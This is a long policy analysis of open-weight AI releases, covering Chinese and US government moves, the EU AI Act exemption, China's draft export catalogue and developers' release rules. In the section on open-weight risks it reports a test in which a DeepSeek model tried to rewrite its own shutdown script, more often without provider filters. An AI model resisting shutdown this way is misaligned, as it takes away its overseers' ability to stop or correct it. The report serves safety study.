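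In China, official attention followed DeepSeek's releases. According to Stanford HAI, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide notice. By March 2025, two months after R1 appeared, at least 72 local government agencies had integrated versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Later that year, the government encouraged universities to count open-source work alongside publications when evaluating academics. The five-year plan outline of March 2026 called for building up open-source systems, although ChinaTalk points out that this line was not about AI. By then, party newspapers were using "open source" as a metaphor for China's whole approach to development.

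Adoption abroad gave officials a reason to keep going. Chinese open models' share of worldwide use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe what the government gains from this:

- It partly makes up for a shortage of computing power. Liang told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing capacity. Developers around the world improve published models at no cost to China.
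- Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they hold. This matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from NVIDIA.
- Developing countries that adopt Chinese models may adopt Chinese technical standards too. In July 2026, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.
- Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

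Chinese chip makers and public bodies need only their own copies of the weights, which they could get through private contracts. But China gets free improvements from developers abroad and influence over technical standards only if foreigners can download the weights. These benefits give the government a reason to tolerate the release of strong models to rivals.

### Openness and control

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers took the line as a promise to keep publishing open models. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014. Webster thinks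 the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster also argues that the Chinese government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and watch what they post, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people can run such large models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones.

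Chinese officials have nevertheless discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the talks, which the commerce ministry led in the month before 8 July with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The sources said the scope was unsettled and any limits might apply only to future models.

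Reuters found a hint of what the rules might look like in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, which summarised a discussion among legal experts in May. Cheung and Wang trace the proposal to Chen Bing of Nankai University. It would require developers only to register basic open-source technology. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive technology. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea to the public.

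Chinese firms kept releasing open models immediately after the talks. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Alibaba, which had attended the meetings, published its largest model in August, and Z.ai went on to release GLM-5.3. Chinese lab leaders at the Shanghai conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They had reason to tell foreign visitors this whether or not it was true, but their firms' releases that summer support their account. The government's export-control draft followed in October.

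The Chinese government has also reminded AI firms of its interest through controls on travel and foreign acquisitions. In May it began requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). A month earlier, the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Neither measure concerns open weights, but a founder who has dealt with these officials is unlikely to publish a model against their wishes.

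### Whether the state paid for open models

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese government has spent on open models. RedMonk says the National AI Industry Investment Fund, worth about $8 billion, has helped subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. ChinaTalk wrote in April 2026 that money for open-source development "hasn't materialized" and that the state had only begun to support AI labs.

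The fund covers much more than open models. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, two ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan for young companies at every stage of AI, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. The government's semiconductor fund has raised about 687 billion yuan in three rounds, more than eleven times as much. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* also finds that models receive less direct state support than the hardware they run on.

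Individual firms' records are more informative than the size of the fund. Stanford HAI lists state entities among Z.ai's investors, but it found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct state support. That changed in June 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that a state-backed AI fund invested directly and has voting rights, while the other investors do not and must leave their money in for five years. State-owned investors then supplied about 28 billion yuan of the second round.

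ChinaTalk was right about DeepSeek when it published in April, and RedMonk's account of DeepSeek has become more accurate since June. RedMonk gives no amounts for any of the four firms, and Stanford HAI names large technology companies, not the state, as Moonshot's backers. DeepSeek published V3, R1 and V4 before the state invested, so state money cannot explain those releases, though it may help pay for the next one.

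China's government has also helped in less direct ways. Stanford HAI describes public spending on engineering education, research and computing centres, as well as local government funding for projects with ties to open-source communities. All of this lowers the cost of building a model, but most of it also helps firms that keep their weights private.

State funding also comes with pressure for early results. Wang describes how national funds pass money to regional funds, which pass it to private managers. The national funds plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private investors usually have a clause that lets them demand their money back if a firm misses a target, such as a deadline for listing its shares. A start-up funded through this chain may face the same high r as one with ordinary venture investors,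 and so the same pressure to charge for its models. DeepSeek's state fund avoided this chain by investing directly.

### The American plan and the threatened ban

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted by bturtel in *Flooding the AI Frontier*. But the plan left the choice to each developer. It offered a supportive environment, such as easier access to computing for start-ups and academics, but no payment for publishing a model.

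A year later the administration turned its attention to the Chinese models that American companies had adopted. On 20 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios reported a renewed push inside the government for restrictions. Officials were considering purchasing limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

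华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) draws on the same report to give a fuller history of the push. In 2025 the commerce department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have barred American firms from dealing with them without a licence. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, and the White House considered an order that would have let companies use the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. Officials who worried about harm to innovation stopped the draft rules, but Sriram Krishnan, a leading advocate of open competition, had since left the White House. A source close to the government told Axios that leading labs or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. Habibi's theory predicts this kind of lobbying by firms with a large lead.

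That week, the treasury secretary and the president's science adviser publicly raised the possibility of a ban and sanctions, according to RedMonk. An official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned NVIDIA chips and distilling American models, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who said that restrictions would only expose weaknesses in American AI (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

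Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be hard to enforce because companies can keep and run weights they have already downloaded. Despite the threat, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the accusation. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

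### The industry letter

American companies objected quickly. A trade association of small start-ups opposed a ban within two days, and on 24 July Huang posted an open letter in his first tweet. Its early signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and Meta, but not Anthropic.

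The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also asked it to distinguish distillation, which they called a widely used technique, from unlawful copying. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release or easily trace altered copies, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

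Signing the letter is weak evidence that a firm will publish its own best model. Google and OpenAI signed but kept their flagship models closed. Many other signatories, such as the hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks AI, sell access to models that others trained and would have lost business under a ban on Chinese models. The letter is better evidence of how many American companies depend on open models than of how many intend to release one.

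### Whether American policy produced a release

OpenAI decided to release an open model before the Action Plan came out. It had announced in the spring that it was working on one, and it published gpt-oss in August 2025, about two weeks after the plan, which is too short a time to train and test a model. OpenAI also said that Chinese open models had motivated the release, as bturtel recounts. The Action Plan may have made the release more welcome in Washington.

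Meta's releases are a harder case. Zuckerberg announced Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, 17 days after the industry letter, and in October Meta presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. A ban on Chinese models would have removed Meta's strongest open rivals from its home market, so even the threat of a ban made an American open model more valuable. If Meta expected buyers to move away from Kimi K3, it would have wanted to have an alternative ready.

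However, Meta had said in April, before anyone outside Moonshot had seen Kimi K3, that the Muse family would include open models. In early September RedMonk was still waiting for Muse Glimmer's weights, which suggests that the July threat had not made Meta hurry. Meta also kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. The threat may have affected how Meta advertised Muse Spark Open, and perhaps its timing, but Meta's commercial position could explain the decision to publish a weaker model and sell a stronger one without any government influence.

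The American action with the clearest effect on demand for open weights was a June 2026 government order that Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers in other countries learned that Washington could cut off a service they relied on, but that nobody could cut off a model they had already downloaded.

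### Countries that want to run their own model

Governments without a leading AI company often want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can keep running without a foreign firm's permission. Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang explain that a closed model from a domestic firm keeps data in the country and under local oversight, but the firm can still withdraw it. A government that holds the weights can keep running the model even if the firm does.

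In Europe, governments' demand for control over the models they use has helped Mistral, whose customers include France's armed forces. But a ministry needs only its own copy of the weights, which a supplier can provide under a private contract without publishing them. Most of Mistral's revenue growth came while its main commercial models were closed or restricted, so this demand does not by itself lead a firm to publish. It does reduce the revenue a firm loses by publishing, because customers who pay for installation and support will keep paying after the weights are public. Switzerland's public consortium, which sells nothing, released its model in full.

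In the Gulf, the state often develops the models itself. Abu Dhabi's government-run Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence that required royalties on larger commercial uses, but within days it dropped the royalties and switched to the Apache licence. When it released the much larger Falcon 180B that September, it barred companies from selling hosted access without its permission, much as Mistral did with Large 4 three years later. A government laboratory has no investors to repay and wants mostly prestige and influence from a release (P), so its decision to publish is less surprising than its attempt to protect the revenue from its largest model.

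Some governments meet the demand with another country's weights. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model, and Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, which a state university and the AI company G42 released in 2025, builds on an earlier Qwen model. Both choices add to A for Alibaba, and Stanford HAI suggests that Singapore's choice may attract customers from across South-East Asia to Alibaba's cloud. It also warns that open weights do not always bring independence. Customers who use DeepSeek's models through Huawei's cloud in South Africa and other African countries still depend on a foreign company for the computers.

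### Different choices under the same government

American analysts often treat China's openness in AI as a national strategy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI and that most Chinese labs publish their weights. If national strategy strongly predicted openness, firms in the same country would make similar choices. The table shows what fifteen well-known developers did with their strongest models in spring 2026.

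| Country | Published the weights | Kept them private |
|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent |
| United States | NVIDIA, IBM | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |

Four of the eight Chinese firms published their strongest model, compared with two of the seven American ones, so a firm's country changes the odds. But it does not improve a yes-or-no forecast. Guessing "private" for all fifteen firms would be wrong six times. Knowing each firm's country would leave the total at six, because the best guess for the American firms would still be "private", which is wrong twice, and either guess for the Chinese firms would be wrong four times. The list is short and a different choice of firms would change the numbers, but adding a few firms would not remove the split within China.

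Ties to the state don't explain the split either. Z.ai, which had state investors, published its weights, and so did DeepSeek, which had none at the time. Alibaba and ByteDance attended the same meetings with the commerce ministry in the summer, but Alibaba then published its largest model while ByteDance kept its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January, when the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Both sides were arguing about the firm's interests, while the government praised open source throughout.

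Part of the difference between Chinese and American firms comes from their customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li also said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Unlike an American firm, a Chinese firm would face this distrust whatever its government said about open source. A shortage of computing power and distance from the frontier also push Chinese firms towards openness, so a forecast that already includes these factors should give little extra weight to nationality.

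A government ban on publishing weights would override a firm's commercial reasons for releasing them. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, says China may find open models too dangerous to release once they approach Mythos's abilities in cyberattack and biology. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models, since both serve China's interests. A ban on publishing the strongest models would change little for ByteDance, which keeps its models closed, but Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to find another way to reach the foreign customers who now download their weights.

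## Laws and export rules on releasing weights

A law can affect whether a firm releases its weights without banning release. If the law exempts open models from rules that apply to closed ones, releasing weights costs less. If it requires a permit or holds the developer liable for what others do with the weights, the expected legal cost (L) rises. The European Union has an exemption for open models that excludes the largest ones. China is drafting a permit system, and American law still leaves most of the choice to the firm.

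### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including a foreign firm that uploads weights to a public site. The provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

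To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a firm must publish a model's weights, describe its architecture and use, and license it so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it. The firm need not publish the training data, which makes the test easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or require separate commercial agreements for some uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence meets these conditions. The licences for Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open appear not to, because each requires some companies to ask for a separate agreement.

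A firm that loses the exemption has to do some paperwork, much of which a serious developer does anyway. For Moonshot or Mistral, a host fee is probably worth more than the exemption.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. These risks do not depend on the licence, and the Act's preamble states that compliance may be harder to secure once the weights are released.

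Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek V3 had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1, nearly four times the limit. AMD's name for its copy of the largest Qwen3.8 indicates 95 billion active weights, so that model would pass the limit after 17.5 trillion tokens, and the earlier Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. Most new flagships are therefore probably above the limit, where open and closed models carry the same duties and the exemption gives firms no reason to publish weights.

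The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets firms show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable model is available to download, so a strong open release reduces the security duties on weaker closed models.

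The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be roughly $6 billion.

A closed developer can obey a withdrawal order by switching the model off, but an open developer can only stop distributing it. L is therefore higher for an open model above the threshold than for a closed one, although the written duties are the same.

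So far firms have responded by leaving Europeans out of some licences. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its terms did not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the models that accept images. MiniMax's licence for H3 has a similar exclusion. Neither firm closed its models everywhere. Mistral published Large 4 and Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, after the Commission's powers had taken effect.

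### How strict a definition of openness should be

A definition of "open source" that is too loose rewards firms that release little, but firms may not open their models at all if the definition is too strict. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of definition using a game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model, for example to medicine.

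The developer starts with a model of performance α₀. A regulator announces θ, the degree of openness between 0 and 1 that counts as open source, and p, the cost of the duties on any model that falls short. The developer and the specialist bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue. The developer then chooses its openness ω, and the specialist improves the model's performance to α₁, which also equals the revenue it earns. Their profits are

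developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The developer pays p only if ω is below θ. Openness replaces the developer's share of the revenue with a gain in reputation, ε, and adds a release cost, α₀ω, for documentation and safety work. It also moves the cost of running the model, c, to the specialist, but makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve.

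Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist's best response:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

A developer that stays almost fully closed gets no improvement from the specialist and earns (δ − c)α₀ − p. The developer instead opens just enough to meet the definition if that earns more, and leaves the market if both choices lose money.

The table shows this calculation for a weak and a strong model, with ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01, values from one of Qiu and colleagues' illustrations. It fixes δ at one half, but in the full game the two firms renegotiate their shares when the rules change.

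| Starting performance, α₀ | Definition, θ | What a rising penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak) | 0.2 | The developer opens once p passes 0.11 |
| 5 (strong) | 0.2 | The developer opens once p passes 1.31 |
| 0.5 (weak) | 0.5 | The developer leaves once p passes 0.245, without ever opening |
| 5 (strong) | 0.5 | The developer leaves once p passes 2.45, without ever opening |

Under the looser definition, the owner of the strong model will open it only if the penalty is twelve times as large. Under the stricter definition, no penalty in this example would lead the owner to open it.

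The full game follows the same pattern. For a very weak model, with α₀ at 0.1, the right rule can leave both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. For a stronger model, with α₀ at 1, a stricter definition can still produce more openness, but the specialist gains what the developer loses. If the definition is too strict relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps its model closed, and both firms are worse off. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that penalties should rise with a model's performance.

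European law does nearly the opposite. Below the systemic-risk threshold p is small, and above it a firm has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights, so the term that rewards openness disappears. The theory would therefore predict that the exemption affects release decisions only for weak models, which firms already have commercial reasons to publish.

The effect of a legal benefit for open models also depends on how the law defines openness. Singapore's framework, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, calls for all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain a model. Commercial firms seldom publish all of that, so a benefit that required it would probably reach very few of them.

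The game has one developer and no rival hosts, so it leaves out the main reason start-ups lose money by publishing weights. It also treats higher performance only as a benefit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also weigh safety, and for the strongest models, safety may matter more than the incentives in the game.

### China's draft export catalogue

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of banned and restricted technologies. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision as announcement no. 48 (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI: large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

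China has proposed export controls on 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. It would ban exports of 14 and require a licence to export the rest. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's explanation, the banned technologies include technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and any model offered as a service after training on China's "core data", a legal term for data that bears on national security or other vital interests. Technology for discovering software vulnerabilities with AI would need a licence.

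Ordinary use of Chinese models abroad falls outside the controls, because the ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends requests to an API receives only answers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes how the ministry would treat other arrangements, which the table lists in order of difficulty.

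| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The Chinese firm's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
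| Unpublished model installed on a foreign customer's computers | Needs an ordinary licence |

The last row implies that a Chinese firm would find it easier to publish its weights for everyone than to sell one private copy to a foreign bank or ministry. The draft therefore gives firms with such customers a small extra reason to open their weights. It gives other firms a small reason to keep theirs closed, because selling through an API needs no licence.

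Needing an ordinary export licence would be a serious obstacle to releasing weights. China's general rules on technology exports give the ministries up to 30 working days to judge an application and 15 more to issue the licence, for a maximum of about nine weeks. A wait that long would have doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the best closed models at release, and it is longer than interest in a new open model usually lasts.

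### Which models exceed the limits

The draft restricts the core technology of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion weights, or performs among the top ten models in the world, according to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account linked to state television, gives the same three thresholds, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms the one for the number of weights.

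| Model | Weights | Test it meets | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Public before the draft, so outside it |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Open version outside, unpublished features not |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Rank | Public before the draft, so outside it |
| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed, so within it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Size | Published after the draft appeared |
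| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Closed, so within it |

The limit on training probably matters least for now. With 95 billion active weights, Qwen3.8 would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times as many as Qwen3 used. Later trial-and-error training would add to the total number of operations, though.

Size is a cruder measure because models have grown so fast that most Chinese flagships may soon exceed the limit, even if they are far from the frontier. The ministry has promised to drop technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. A model kept to 1.9 trillion weights to avoid a licence could still need one because of its rank, as DeepSeek V4-Pro would have. Several open models already rank in the top ten, so the rank test alone would cover much of what foreigners now want to download.

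Agents have separate limits. According to 南风窗, a planning system is restricted if it can break a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success on the steps. A system is also restricted if it can coordinate 60 or more agents at once to a set standard, or choose reliably among 200 outside tools. The restriction becomes a ban if a firm builds a high-performing agent mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

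The ban on malicious-code technology may be the hardest entry to apply. It clearly covers a tool built to write malware, but it is less clear whether it covers a general model that can do the same after a little extra training. If officials treated such a model as banned, an automatic licence would not help. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, which should make officials less likely to treat it as banned.

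### Registration since October

Firms must already register exports of the listed technologies, and must keep doing so until the final catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also covers exports under way on 16 October.

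The form has fields for the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. These fields suit a contract with one buyer better than a file that anyone may download for free. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to proceed.

By 22 October, according to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, all within six days. Stan (2026) reported this in English three days later in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. "Clear" slightly overstates what happened, since the two firms had completed a temporary registration and the licensing system did not yet exist.

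Moonshot provides a second test, which, unlike the first, was not chosen as an example by a state-linked account. Moonshot took only two days longer to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November than K3's in July, so registration can't have caused much delay.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration duty remains in place until a final catalogue replaces it. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights the next day. The draft rules are a weak explanation for that decision, because Alibaba could have applied for the easy treatment the ministry promised and had withheld the weights of several flagship models before anyone proposed the rules. DeepSeek kept its commitment to open weights in its December risk policy, which also sets internal approval tiers.

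### Whether the licences will stay automatic

In the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that foreign start-ups and researchers worry China may "pull the plug" on models they depend on. She thinks Beijing is not doing so now but "is making clear that it can".

The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that open-source releases will get licences almost as soon as firms file for them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, likewise describes simplified licensing for open-source exports and an exclusion for technology already in the public domain. Developers abroad can therefore keep every Chinese model they have downloaded. The October and November releases support the ministry's account of the near term.

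Firms' freedom to release future models is less secure. Even with an automatic licence, a firm must tell officials about a release beforehand, and officials could stop granting licences automatically without designing a new system. Because the test depends on a model's rank, it will also always cover the best models, even as models improve. Until October, officials who disliked a release had to rely on informal pressure. A final catalogue would give them a legal way to hold it back.

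A small chance of refusal should change few decisions. Suppose publishing would leave a firm $10 million better off than staying closed, and the ministry refuses one application in twenty. A refused firm can still sell the closed model, so the expected gain falls only to $9.5 million, less the cost of applying, and the firm would still apply. The catalogue would reduce open releases mainly through refusals, long delays, or officials who later hold an unwelcome application against the firm. Foreign developers might also invest less in Chinese models if they are unsure of getting later versions, which would lower A for every Chinese developer.

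The draft gives little reason to change a forecast until the first refusal. A large revision would be justified if one major open model were refused, or if release delays grew from two weeks to two months at several Chinese firms at once.

### American rules

Under the US Commerce Department's regulations, technology and software generally do not need an export licence once someone has made them available to the public without restriction. China's draft rules would also exempt weights that are already public, but would require a licence to publish a new restricted model.

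In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number that now appears in China's draft. The framework did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

The department can also act against a single company, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two closed-weight Anthropic models. It had withdrawn that order by 6 July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. A similar order could stop a firm from publishing new weights, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

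State laws impose reporting duties on open developers and could expose them to liability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It fines them up to $1 million per violation. The duties are the same for open and closed models, so they give firms little reason to choose one over the other.

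California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers liable for failing to prevent catastrophic harm from their models, including versions that someone else had modified for less than $10 million. Closed developers can monitor and refuse such modifications, but open developers would have been liable for changes they could not control. Such a rule would raise L for open models much more than any current American reporting duty does.

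### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. In the United States, both depend on whether the ban stops American firms from publishing weights or stops Americans from using Chinese models.

A US ban on publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did.

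Weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code because nobody writes them by hand or reads them, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. A narrow ban on releasing models that officials had shown to be dangerous might therefore survive in court. A general ban would be harder to defend, especially since the Commerce Department's advisers concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead.

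The Commerce Department could use its power over technology from foreign adversaries against Chinese models, as it did in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. But the emergency-powers law behind that power does not let the government block the import of "informational materials". Two courts relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is an open question.

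Kaspersky's program also stops being useful without regular updates from the company, so blocking the updates enforces the ban. A downloaded model keeps working without updates from its developer. The US government could make American hosting companies and the main download sites remove Chinese models, but it could not recover the copies on private machines.

A ban on Chinese models would be even harder to apply to altered versions. Covering them would force American companies to withdraw their own products, since most of their recent large open models build on Chinese ones. If the ban exempted them, anyone could briefly fine-tune a Chinese model and release it under another name.

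Even a ban that some users evaded would reduce what Chinese firms earn. American hosts would stop offering Kimi K3, and Moonshot would lose any licence fees they pay, along with its own American API customers. DeepSeek charges hosts nothing, so it would lose only its American API customers and the American developers who build on its models.

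## Firms' own safety rules for releasing weights

A government can keep a dangerous model from spreading only if it acts before anyone downloads the weights, when usually only the developer has tested what the model can do. Several developers have written their own rules for deciding whether to release weights. These rules cover harm to people outside the firm, which the sum of the firm's own gains and losses leaves out. They also set a condition for release, so a model that fails it can't be released, however much adoption the firm expects.

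### Why the same model is more dangerous with open weights

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can skip the developer's filters and train away the model's refusals. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test of the filters' effect by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The exact figures call for some caution because the article is unsigned and puts DeepSeek's headquarters in the wrong city.

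Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that retraining a model on harmless material may make it behave worse, and that standard tests often miss the change.

A developer cannot recall published weights, so a danger it misses in testing does far more harm than it would in a closed model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having an undiscovered ability that would cause $10 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer finds and blocks the ability after two months, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 2 = $1 million. If the weights are public, the harm might continue for two years, until defences improve, and the expected harm is $12 million. Tests that halve the chance of missing the ability would reduce the expected harm by $0.5 million for the closed model and $6 million for the open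 one. A developer that cares about this harm should therefore test an open model for longer, even if it has already sold the same model through an API.

DeepSeek knew about the safety risks of open models well before it wrote a rule for releasing weights. In September 2025 it published a peer-reviewed study of its R1 and V3 models in *Nature*. The study found that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). Seven months later DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence.

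### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide on future releases. DeepSeek approves models for its own website and API separately from open weights, so a model that it clears for the API may still fail the test for open release. 刘 explains that, for every model it intends to open, DeepSeek will run tests without the filters that protect its own service.

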